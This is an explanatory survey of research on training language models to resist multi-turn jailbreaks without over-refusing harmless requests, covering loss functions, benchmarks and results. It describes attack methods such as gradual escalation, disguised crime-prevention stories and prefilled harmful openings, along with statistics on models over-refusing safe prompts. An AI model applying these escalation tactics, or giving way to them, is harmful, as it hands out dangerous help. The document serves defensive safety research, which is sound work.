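# Training AI refusals that hold through long adversarial conversations without refusing harmless requests

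## What a refusal has to withstand, and how success is measured

A refusal is a reply that declines to give the harmful help requested, such as writing working malware or helping to harass someone. A language model writes text in tokens (a short word, or part of a longer one) and chooses each based on all the text before it. This process doesn't rule out harmful text, so developers of chat assistants have to train the models further to refuse.

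Refusal training mostly works when someone asks for harmful help outright. It works much less well against a multi-turn attack, which is an attempt to get harmful help over several messages, each of which may look innocent. Training hard against attacks can also easily increase over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one.

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) test four defences built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The developers of one defence, Cygnet, had reported that no automated attack succeeded, but the red teamers succeeded against Cygnet on 70.4% of the tasks. Across the four defences, about 92% of the successful attacks took more than one turn. Li and colleagues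 advise caution in comparing the human and automated success rates, which differ both in who attacked (people or programs) and in whether the attack was a conversation or a single message. Newer models of this size remain vulnerable to multi-turn attacks. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed attack conversations written by humans to two newer open models that had received no special training against them. Only 38.0% of the conversations ended safely with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 22.3% with Qwen3-8B.

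### The reply depends on the whole conversation, and the intent is hidden

At each turn the model receives the conversation so far and produces the next reply. Let $x_t$ be the user's message at turn $t$, $y_t$ the model's reply, and $H_t = (x_1, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x_t)$ the history up to that point. A model with weights $\theta$ defines a probability distribution over replies, and the actual reply is a draw from it:

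$$y_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid H_t)$$

The user's purpose appears nowhere in this formula. Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, write an attack as a chain that begins with a malicious intent $I$, where $A$ is the attacker and $T$ the target model:

$$I \xrightarrow{A} x_1 \xrightarrow{T} y_1 \xrightarrow{A} x_2 \xrightarrow{T} y_2 \cdots \xrightarrow{T} y_N$$

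An attacker's intent shapes every message they write, but the target model receives only the messages. If a pharmacist and a poisoner type the same questions about drug interactions, the model draws its replies to both from the same distribution, so any behavior the developer trains for one will also apply to the other.

This largely explains why a model can refuse a request and then grant it piece by piece. A direct request contains nearly all the evidence about intent in one message, whereas a multi-turn attack spreads that evidence over the history. The payload turn, where the attack asks for the harmful content itself, may then read as a small follow-up to something the model has already written. The model's own earlier replies are also part of $H_t$, so after several cooperative replies, another is the most likely continuation. Attackers differ in their escalation strategy, the general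 pattern by which the conversation moves from harmless to harmful requests, but all the patterns exploit these facts.

Training the model to refuse whenever anything in the conversation history looks suspicious would stop the poisoner, but it would also block the pharmacist's harmless request.

### Three ways to train a refusal

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest method. The developer assembles a set $D$ of histories $x$, each with a reply $y$ worth imitating (a refusal where the conversation is an attack, a helpful answer where it is harmless), and adjusts the weights to make those replies more probable, token by token:

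$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D} \sum_{j=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

Here $y_j$ is the $j$-th token of the reply and $y_{<j}$ are the tokens before it. The loss is small when the model assigns high probability to every token of the target reply. It uses only good examples, so the model gets no direct signal about which replies to avoid.

Preference optimization works from pairs instead: for the same history $x$, a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward model $r$ to such pairs and then searches for the policy that maximizes

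$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(P\|Q)=\sum P\log(P/Q)$, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It penalizes drift away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The best policy for this objective determines the reward, up to a term that depends only on $x$, and that term cancels when one compares two replies to the same $x$. What remains is the DPO loss. Give each reply a score, $s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$, which is positive when training has made the reply more probable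 than it was before. With $\sigma$ the logistic function, the loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Each training step raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, giving the most weight to pairs that the current model ranks in the wrong order. For refusal training, $y_w$ is a safe reply to an attack and $y_l$ is a harmful one. In a harmless conversation, $y_w$ is the helpful answer and $y_l$ is a needless refusal.

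Reinforcement learning lets the model generate its own replies during training and scores them. The variant most common in this field is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. For each prompt, the model produces a group of $G$ replies with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. Each reply's advantage is its reward relative to the rest of the group. If $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s_r$ the standard deviation of its rewards, the advantage of reply $i$ is

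$$\hat{A}_i = (r_i - \bar r)\,/\,s_r$$

and training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y^{(i)}|}\sum_{j}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,j}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,j},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}\right]$$

where $\rho_{i,j}$ is the probability of token $j$ of reply $i$ under the current weights, divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The clipping limits how much any one batch can change the model. A worked case makes the advantage concrete. Ma and colleagues draw 16 replies per prompt and give each a reward of 1 or 0. If 12 of the 16 earn the reward, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. The rare failures get the stronger push. If all 16 replies earn the same reward, every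 advantage is zero and the prompt teaches nothing, which is why Ma and colleagues use a group that large. *DeepSeekMath* also separates a single reward at the end of an output from rewards at every step. In a conversation this becomes a choice between rewarding the last turn alone and rewarding each turn.

### Refusals a few tokens deep

Trained refusals also give way because safety training acts mainly on the first few words of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time on a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions. They then tested the base version of the model, without safety training, and forced its replies to open with a refusal phrase. The longest phrase reduced the share of instructions that received harmful answers from 68.6%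 to 2.1%. A few words were enough to make a model without safety training look nearly as safe as a trained one, because text that starts with an apology rarely goes on to give the instructions.

In the reverse experiment, Qi and colleagues started the safety-trained model's response with the first few tokens of a harmful answer and let it continue. The rate of harmful answers rose to 42.1% with five such tokens and to 57.0% with forty. Along harmful answers, the per-token KL divergence between the trained and base models was large over the first few tokens and small afterwards, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment. In an extreme case, for a harmful answer $u$ with first token $u_1$, training could set $\pi(u_1\mid x)=0$ and leave $\pi(u_{>1}\mid x,u_1)=1$. The probability of the whole harmful answer, which is the product of the two, is then zero, so the model looks safe, but it would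 still complete the answer if something got it past $u_1$.

Neither standard kind of training teaches a model to recover after it begins a harmful answer. People who write example replies for SFT never write one that starts giving harmful instructions and then breaks off to refuse. In RLHF the model is rewarded for its own replies, and once it has learned to open with an apology, it almost never produces the harmful openings from which it could learn to recover. Qi and colleagues therefore used a machine to generate the missing examples. They paired 256 harmful instructions with refusals that often begin only after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. Fine-tuning on these, mixed with ordinary instructions, cut the success rate of the forty-token attack from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's win rate on a general helpfulness test fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

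These models date from 2023 and 2024, and their shallowness is more a result of the usual training than a fixed limit. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a staged form of preference training that, across three models, suppresses unsafe text about three times as strongly in total as standard DPO, with much of the gain well past the opening tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tests inserting the marker tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful reply. The model's hidden states at those tokens separate harmful from harmless text very clearly, and more clearly the longer the reply has run. The model therefore seems to have the information needed for a late refusal even when it doesn't refuse.

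How much of this applies to conversations is less clear. Qi and colleagues let the attacker write the start of the model's reply, which a person typing into a chat window normally can't do. Ma and colleagues argue that a multi-turn attacker gets the same result without this access, by steering the conversation until the model's next reply naturally begins with compliance. That seems likely and fits how the attacks look, but experiments in which the start of the reply is written for the model don't test it directly.

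### Scripted and adaptive attackers

In a scripted attack, the tester sends a fixed sequence of user messages $x_1, x_2, \dots$ regardless of how the model answers. An adaptive attacker chooses each message based on the model's earlier replies, so $x_t$ depends on $y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}$ as well as on the intent.

Scripted attacks take few resources to run, and they allow fair comparison because every defence faces identical words. But if the model declines at turn 3, the script continues at turn 4 as though the model had answered, whereas a real attacker would rephrase, retreat a little or start again. A good score against scripts may therefore be a poor predictor of how well a defence holds against a determined person. Ma and colleagues both train and test with scripts, and they list adaptive attackers as an open limitation.

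*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known automatic adaptive attacker. One model drafts several plans for reaching a harmful goal, another conducts the conversation, and a third scores every reply from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). When the score drops, the system revises its last message. When a plan runs out without success, the system extends it, up to a limit of seven turns in the main experiments. The attack counts as successful if any reply scores 5.

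The red teamers behind the human attacks that Li and colleagues gathered adapted freely as they worked. Replaying their messages to a different model means following a fixed script that worked against another model's replies. The 70.4% for Cygnet came from live attackers, while the 38.0% safe rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct came from a replay, so the two figures measure different things even though they rest on the same collection of attacks.

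### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that obtain harmful help, as scored by a judge, meaning a model or rule that labels a request or reply as harmful, safe or a refusal. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write it as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, b\big)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the target model's answer to the $i$-th test case, $b$ the harmful behaviour the attacker wants, and $c$ a judge that returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The safe rate is the share of attack conversations that end without harmful help. It equals one minus the attack success rate if both use the same conversations and the same judge, and if both look only at the end. An attack that counts success at any turn can score higher on the very same transcripts.

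Small choices in how an evaluation is set up can change its results considerably. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different set-ups in earlier work, and found that changing how many tokens the target model may generate could move the success rate by up to 30% under the older judges, which searched replies for set phrases. Judges built from language models have replaced most of those, but they often give different verdicts on the same conversation.

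The largest distortion usually comes from the number of tries. Suppose one attempt at a given harmful goal succeeds with probability $p$, and the tester makes $k$ independent attempts and counts the goal as reached if any of them works. The rate is then

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| Success per try | 1 try | 3 tries | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 40.1% | 92.3% |
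| 20% | 20.0% | 48.8% | 89.3% | over 99.9% |

A model that resists 95% of individual attempts can thus have a 5% attack success rate in one paper and 92% in another, and both figures can be correct. In X-Teaming, Rahman and colleagues attacked a Llama-3-8B model with some multi-turn safety training and achieved 70.7% of their goals with 10 plans per goal and 97.6% with 40. The formula gives a similar result, since 70.7% in 10 independent tries implies about 11.5% per try, and therefore 99.3% in 40. The observed rate is slightly lower and did not rise further with 50 plans. One would expect this because goals differ in difficulty, so extra tries soon succeed on the easy goals and add little on the hard ones. The number of tries also matters when interpreting the paper's most striking result, a 96.2% success rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, for which the attacker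 had up to 50 plans per goal.

Whether a test should allow an attacker many tries depends on the threat. Somebody who wants dangerous instructions can open a new conversation as often as the provider allows, so counting any success is realistic for that person, but it's a poor guide to how often an ordinary conversation goes wrong. Li and colleagues allowed up to three human attempts per task, and for comparison counted a task as broken if any of six automated attacks succeeded. The humans' success rate was still 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher on the three open defences, so extra tries alone don't explain their lead.

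Over-refusal needs its own measure, since a model that refused every message would have a perfect safe rate. Testers send harmless requests and report the share the model refuses. *OR-Bench* (2024) gives the usual definition of over-refusal, which is failing to provide a helpful response when a safe and plausible one exists. Some testers also record partial refusals, in which the model declines and then answers, and including them raises the total.

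### The tests that recur

HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images, in seven categories that range from cybercrime to harassment. It supplies only goals, so anyone using it for multi-turn work must add the conversations. Li and colleagues' Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ) is a collection of successful attacks, with 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations. X-Teaming, when used as a test, is an adaptive attacker that testers run afresh against each model, so it has no fixed conversations.

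The other tests measure over-refusal. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions of ten types, such as how to kill a Python process, that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, along with 200 unsafe contrasts. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Röttger and colleagues attributed this to oversensitivity to particular words. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) extended the idea with XSB, which has 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts of twelve types, including role play and requests to translate alarming sentences. OR-Bench uses an automated pipeline to generate large numbers of harmless prompts that are likely to be refused.

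Scores on these tests are not interchangeable. Ma and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without additional training, refused 10.0% of the safe prompts in XSTest and 30.0% of those in XSB. With 250 prompts, the XSTest figure has a margin of error of nearly four percentage points either way, so a two-point change after new training may be noise.

A more serious gap is that XSTest, XSB and OR-Bench all consist of single messages. A model could pass them and still start refusing harmless requests ten turns into a conversation, which is the fault one would expect from training against multi-turn attacks. Yuan and colleagues built a companion set, MS-XSB, to test for this, with 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fully or partly refused only 3.9% of the single safe prompts in XSB, but its compliance in the multi-turn scenarios averaged somewhere above 60%.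 The scenario prompts are harder, since many would be unsafe outside their fictional or professional setting, but the drop is large enough that low over-refusal on single messages isn't sufficient evidence that a model will rarely over-refuse in conversation.

### Four approaches and three disputes

Researchers have tried several ways to improve on ordinary refusal training. Some collect attack conversations and fine-tune models on safe replies to them. Rahman and colleagues produced 30,000 such conversations. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* that defences built from a fixed stock of attacks always trail behind new ones. They instead use self-play, training an attacker and a defender against each other so that each adapts to the other. Ma and colleagues have the model state whether it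 will comply or refuse before it replies, and related work alters the model's internal representations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Others prefer safe completion, in which the model gives whatever help is safe and withholds the rest. Still others add checks outside the model. Kuo and colleagues, for example, use a separate moderator to warn the target model of a suspicious conversation.

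Across these approaches, researchers disagree about which turn to train, since the harm happens in the payload turn but the conversation may have gone wrong well before it. They also disagree about how much over-refusal the added robustness causes, and whether better training can prevent it. It is unclear how well the gains carry over to held-out attacks, which are kept out of training and used only for testing. Most of the evidence on all three questions comes from open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the leading models of December 2026.

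## Training on collected multi-turn attacks

When a model refuses a request and then grants it piece by piece, the reason may simply be that its developers trained it only on requests made all at once. Rahman and colleagues point out that safety datasets consist mostly of single prompts, and that the few multi-turn datasets they found were small and narrow. Fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning all average their loss over the histories in the training set. If every harmful example is a first message, the loss doesn't depend on what the model does at turn five, after four cooperative replies. If so, developers could address the problem by collecting many kinds of attack conversations, writing a good reply to each, and training on those.

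Several results fit this explanation. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which studied the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the image-and-text model Qwen2.5-VL, found that models trained on single-turn safety data did well on isolated prompts but very badly in live dialogue. Training on dialogues improved results in both settings. This asymmetry is probably the best argument for multi-turn data, since a single message is a very short conversation. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) reports that several frontier models also looked robust on isolated prompts but failed quickly over a structured dialogue.

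In *Red Queen*, Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o directly for help with 1,400 harmful actions, and it complied 0.6% of the time. When the user claimed over three turns to be preventing somebody else's crime, it complied 87.6% of the time. Most of that increase came from the story itself, which succeeded 64.7% of the time in a single message. Repeating the bare request over three turns succeeded only 0.9% of the time. With Llama-3-8B, spreading the story over three turns lowered the success rate from 36.8% to 13.4%, perhaps because a small model loses track of the scenario. So training data may lack disguised requests as much as long conversations. Collected attack conversations are usually both long and disguised, which makes it hard to tell which property helps in training.

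### From attack conversations to training data

Rahman and colleagues built XGuard-Train, the training set released with X-Teaming, from 10,000 harmful requests in 13 risk categories. They ran their automatic attacker on these requests and obtained about 30,000 conversations, averaging 5.1 turns. Where an attack succeeded, they replaced the harmful reply with a carefully written refusal. Each edited training example has an innocent opening, some ordinary answers, and then a refusal at the point where another model complied.

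They combined Tulu-Mix, a general instruction dataset, with 14,000 of the conversations in a 1:2 ratio, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on the mixture. They compared this with Tulu-Mix alone and with Tulu-Mix plus SafeMTData, an older dataset from the developers of a single attack method, ActorAttack. SafeMTData is about a twentieth the size of XGuard-Train. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

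| Training data | Llama, X-Teaming | Llama, ActorAttack | Qwen, X-Teaming | Qwen, ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-Mix only | 80.5 | 44.0 | 79.2 | 21.4 |
| With SafeMTData | 49.1 | 8.9 | 77.4 | 8.8 |
| With XGuard-Train | 22.6 | 18.9 | 40.9 | 18.2 |

SafeMTData protected well against ActorAttack, the attack used to generate it, but on Qwen it gave hardly any protection against X-Teaming. This is good evidence that a narrow dataset gives narrow protection. It's weaker evidence that XGuard-Train gives broad protection, because XGuard-Train was generated with X-Teaming. ActorAttack is a fairer test of XGuard-Train, and the improvement against it was large on Llama but only about three points on Qwen.

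The figures also depend on how many plans and turns the attacker is allowed. Rahman and colleagues give 22.6% for the Llama model in their text and 52.2% in their table. According to a note to the table, the attacker had its full allowance of 50 plans per goal and ten turns. The lower figure presumably comes from the ordinary setting of ten plans and seven turns.

Both models mostly kept their general abilities. Their scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, didn't change. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama's accuracy stayed at 0.59 but Qwen's fell from 0.70 to 0.63. With SafeMTData, Qwen's fell to 0.33, which suggests that a careless data mixture can do a lot of damage. The over-refusal results are harder to interpret. Rahman and colleagues report XSTest as 100 minus "refusal accuracy", which rose from 24.0 to 28.0 for Llama and fell from 34.9 to 27.8 for Qwen.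 Lower is better, but we can't tell from this score how many of the errors were needless refusals.

XGuard-Train contains only replies to imitate. An earlier dataset, Red Queen Guard, also contains replies to avoid. Jiang and colleagues had combined 40 conversation scenarios with their 1,400 harmful actions, which fall into 14 categories, to make 56,000 attacks. For each pairing of scenario and category they took 20 attacks that had succeeded, which gives 11,200. The harmful reply became the rejected one, and Llama-3.1-405B wrote the preferred one. They then trained three Llama models with DPO:

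| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | AlpacaEval before | AlpacaEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 19.8% | 1.2% | 27.8 | 26.0 |
| 70 billion | 37.9% | 1.3% | 34.9 | 36.8 |
| 405 billion | 50.2% | 0.1% | 32.0 | 32.1 |

Scores on AlpacaEval, which measures how well a model follows ordinary instructions, held up except for a small loss in the smallest model. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, changed by at most 0.3 points. These are among the few results in this field for a model as large as 405 billion parameters. However, the test attacks came from the same set of 56,000 as the training pairs. The results therefore show that the models learned to handle new harmful requests inside familiar kinds of story, but provide little evidence about unfamiliar kinds. Jiang and colleagues ran no over-refusal test, which matters here because a model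 could reach a 1% attack success rate by refusing everyone who mentions a crime they want to prevent.

### Training the turns that come before the harm

A harmful reply often depends on an earlier one that looked harmless. Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *MUSE* for intervening before the turn that requests the harmful content. Their defence, MUSE-D, uses ordinary DPO but adds training pairs from the middle of the conversation. Choosing these middle turns is difficult because nothing harmful has happened yet.

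Yan and colleagues choose them with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs. The search explores many continuations of the conversation so far and records how each one ends. They ran it against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using harmful questions from a dataset called BeaverTails. After each turn, they asked the model the original harmful question, and GPT-4o scored the answer from 1 (very unsafe) to 10 (very safe). A score below 5 counted as a successful attack and earned a reward of 1, while other scores earned 0. On 500 sampled replies, this cut-off agreed with human annotators 88.8% of the time.

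Each turn in the search tree then has two numbers. $N$ is the number of explored conversations that passed through the turn, and $Q$ is the total reward from those conversations. The ratio $Q/N$ estimates how dangerous the turn is. If eight conversations passed through a turn and six of them ended in harm, the ratio is 0.75, even if the reply at that turn was a harmless paragraph of chemistry.

Yan and colleagues build preference pairs from two places in the tree. At the end of each successful attack, the history is the whole conversation plus the original harmful question, and the rejected reply is the unsafe answer. At each intermediate turn where $Q/N$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the history stops at that turn's user message, and the rejected reply is the model's response to it. In both cases the model reflects on the rejected reply and writes a safer version, which becomes the preferred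 reply. The DPO loss includes all the pairs, so the model learns to favour the more guarded reply at the risky turn as well as the refusal at the end. The appendix sets $\tau$ at 5, which can't be right for a ratio that never exceeds 1, so it's unclear how risky a turn had to be to enter the training set.

The training conversations all came from Llama-3-8B. Yan and colleagues used them to train that model and two others, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B, to see whether data on one model's weak points is useful for training another. They tested the models on HarmBench requests with three attacks: Chain of Attack, ActorAttack and their own, MUSE-A. The attack success rates, in percent, were as follows:

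| Model | Attack | Original | Standard DPO | MUSE-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Chain of Attack | 11.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| | ActorAttack | 14.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| | MUSE-A | 36.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | Chain of Attack | 11.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| | ActorAttack | 13.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| | MUSE-A | 44.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chain of Attack | 39.0 | 20.0 | 16.5 |
| | ActorAttack | 57.0 | 38.5 | 14.5 |
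| | MUSE-A | 78.5 | 54.5 | 47.5 |

The paper's headline reduction of up to 24% against standard DPO is in percentage points and comes from one of the nine comparisons, Qwen2.5-7B under ActorAttack. In the other eight, MUSE-D's advantage ranges from 0.5 to 7 points. Every score is a multiple of half a point, which suggests 200 test requests, so the smallest differences amount to one conversation. MUSE-D beat standard DPO in all nine comparisons, which is unlikely to be chance, but on the two Llama models standard DPO already achieved most of the improvement. Comparisons that train rival methods on identical data, such as those by Ma and colleagues, better show how much the choice of method matters.

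Training on the conversations also gave uneven protection against single-message attacks. MUSE-D cut the success rate of an attack using other languages from 80.0% to 42.5% on Llama-3-8B, but on Qwen2.5-7B the rate went from 75.0% to 75.5%.

Yan and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, which seems especially likely with their method. The rejected reply at an intermediate turn may be a good answer to an innocent question, and the model learns to prefer something more cautious. Scores for mathematics and general knowledge barely moved relative to standard DPO. Scores on MT-Bench, the only capability test made up of conversations, fell for all three models, with the largest drop for Llama-3-8B, from 7.14 to 6.71 out of 10. Yan and colleagues regard the declines across their capability tests as insignificant, and they may be, but one would expect this kind of training to make a model slightly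 less helpful in conversation.

### Scoring a reply by where it leads

MUSE-D sorts turns into risky and not risky, and treats all the risky ones alike. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, also consider how large a turn's later consequences are. They object to Ma and colleagues' practice of training only on the last turn, because the model is then never trained on the earlier histories it will meet in use.

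Their objective starts from the same trade-off as RLHF, a high reward against drift from the current model. The reward is now $Q(H_t, y)$, the score that the finished conversation can be expected to get if the model gives reply $y$ at history $H_t$ and carries on as it does at present. The best new policy $\pi_{\text{new}}$ then satisfies

$$Q(H_t,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid H_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid H_t)} + \beta\log Z(H_t)$$

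where $Z(H_t)$ is a normalizing term that doesn't depend on the reply. Subtracting this equation for a second reply $y'$ from the equation for $y$ removes $Z$, just as in DPO. That leaves the unknown $Q$ values. One could train another model to predict them, but Guo and colleagues say that such predictions are often poor in conversations. Instead they let the attacker and the model play on from each reply to the end, and use the two final scores, $R$ and $R'$. With $s_\theta$ the same score as in the DPO loss, measured against the model from the start of the training round, the loss is

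$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MTSA}} = \Big(\big[s_\theta(H_t,y) - s_\theta(H_t,y')\big] - \big[R - R'\big]\Big)^2$$

(The printed formula squares only the reward difference, but the text describes a least-squares problem, which requires squaring the whole expression.)

An example with invented rewards shows what this does. Suppose that at turn 2 of a three-turn conversation, an attacker asks a question that is harmless in itself. The model drafts reply A, which is detailed, and reply B, which is more general. A judge that sees only turn 2 might give A 0.9 and B 0.8, because neither is harmful and A is more useful. After A, the attacker builds on the details at turn 3 and the model completes a set of harmful instructions, so the conversation scores 0.1. After B, the model refuses at turn 3 and the conversation scores 0.7. The difference $R-R'$ is −0.6. Before training, $s_\theta$ is zero for both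 replies, so the loss is 0.36. It reaches zero only when $s_\theta$ is 0.6 lower for A than for B. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds of the model choosing A over B must fall by a factor of about 400, a change that training on turn 3 alone would not directly target.

Suppose a harmless user asks the same question, and the conversation ends well after either reply, scoring 0.9 after A and 0.8 after B. The difference is +0.1, which favours the detailed answer. The model can't distinguish the two users at turn 2, so the squared loss pulls its prediction toward the average of the two differences. If a fraction $p$ of the training conversations with this history are attacks, that average is $0.1 - 0.7p$. The model therefore learns to answer in detail if $p$ is below one seventh and to hold back if it is higher. Training in this way builds in an assumption about how many users are attackers, and the training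 set is likely to contain a much larger proportion of them than the public does.

Scoring a reply by later outcomes is also noisy when it relies on one continuation, since the attacker may have attacked poorly. Guo and colleagues sample several continuations and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, which gives a clear signal but probably exaggerates the difference.

They trained Zephyr-7B-Beta and Llama-2-7B-Chat for three rounds, each with 600 harmful goals, 1,000 harmless prompts and conversations of up to five turns. The reward model scored both safety and helpfulness. They retrained the attacker in every round, so the attacks changed as the model improved. The final attacker's success rate fell from 74.5% to 23.5% on Zephyr and from 50.5% to 24.0% on Llama-2. On Zephyr, the success rates of two attacks that weren't used to produce the training conversations also fell, from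 43.5% to 12.5% for ActorAttack and from 57.5% to 19.5% for the Red Queen attack.

MT-Bench scores stayed within 0.07 of the originals, and AlpacaEval scores fell by about one point on each model. The paper's over-refusal results are inconsistent. Its table shows XSTest scores falling from 0.283 to 0.231 on Zephyr and from 0.340 to 0.252 on Llama-2 (lower is better), but its text, discussing a separate chart, reports a 5.62% increase in needless refusals. The method also used about a fifth more tokens than training on the last turn alone (2,158 against 1,792) because it requires generating the continuations.

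### Whether the data need to be conversations

The strongest challenge to this approach comes from *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that collected the human attacks. They agree that an ordinary single-turn loss guarantees nothing about conversations, and prove that two models can have identical losses on a set of single-turn pairs while one gives an unsafe reply at every turn of a conversation and the other never does. The proof also covers training on any finite set of histories, so adding dialogues doesn't remove the problem. They argue that multi-turn data cover only the strategies in those dialogues.

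Their alternative is to train harder on single requests. Many different conversations end in similar harmful text, so making that text improbable might block them all. Their method weights each token of a safe reply by how much it and the tokens after it contribute to the refusal, and pushes down harmful tokens along with their likeliest substitutes. They bound the expected number of unsafe replies in a conversation by

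$$\big[1-\rho\,(1-e^{2\varepsilon-\Delta})\big]\,B + L$$

Here $B$ is the original model's total tendency to produce unsafe tokens, measured on the new model's conversations. A share $\rho$ of $B$ arises in contexts whose intent matches some training request. Training cuts the unsafe probability on those requests by a factor of at least $e^{\Delta}$. $\varepsilon$ limits how much the models' treatment of an intent can change when it appears in a dialogue, and $L$ is any risk that training adds elsewhere. With $\rho=0.8$, $\Delta=3$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $L=0$, the bound is about 31% of $B$. If $\varepsilon$ rises to 1.5, the bound equals $B$, so it no longer guarantees any reduction.

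The disagreement is about the size of $\varepsilon$. People who favour multi-turn data think it is large, because models treat a disguised goal very differently from a stated one. The theorem doesn't determine its size, so the experiments are more informative. Across five open models of 1 to 27 billion parameters and seven multi-turn attacks, Li and colleagues report lowering the mean attack success rate from 52.81% with earlier methods to 28.98%, while losing at most 1.23 points on two capability tests. So training on conversations isn't strictly necessary for large gains, and some failures attributed to single-turn training may be failures of particular training methods. But more than a quarter of the attacks still succeeded, which leaves plenty of room for multi-turn data to help.

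### Old attacks and missing harmless examples

A fixed dataset also contains only attacks known when it was made. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026), an unrelated paper with the same short title, provides an independent check. It compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with versions trained on XGuard-Train and on Red Queen Guard, under seven attacks with 120 harmful goals. It also counted how many harmless prompts each version answered in full, using XSTest and PHTest, a larger set of harmless prompts that look harmful. All figures are percentages.

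| Test | No extra training | XGuard-Train | Red Queen Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 90.8 | 58.3 | 30.8 |
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 28.3 | 20.8 |
| ActorAttack | 45.0 | 19.2 | 9.2 |
| Chain of Attacks | 98.3 | 79.2 | 45.8 |
| ICON | 86.7 | 65.0 | 80.0 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 80.8 | 37.5 | 47.5 |
| AMA | 48.3 | 23.3 | 28.3 |
| *Mean attack success* | 74.9 | 44.4 | 37.5 |
| *PHTest answered in full* | 93.2 | 83.3 | 71.1 |
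| *XSTest answered in full* | 92.8 | 91.6 | 86.4 |

Training on either dataset lowered the success rate of every attack. XGuard-Train's results were close to those in its own paper. ActorAttack succeeded 19.2% of the time, compared with the 18.9% Rahman and colleagues had measured, and X-Teaming succeeded 58.3% of the time, compared with the 52.2% they had measured with their strongest settings. Red Queen Guard did far worse than in its own paper, which had tested it only on its own kind of attack. The success rate was 1% in that paper but ranged from 9% to 80% here. An attack's age only partly explains its success rate. ICON, from 2026, beat both defences, but AMA, which is equally new, succeeded much less often, and the older Chain of Attacks still succeeded 79.2% of the time against the model trained on XGuard-Train.

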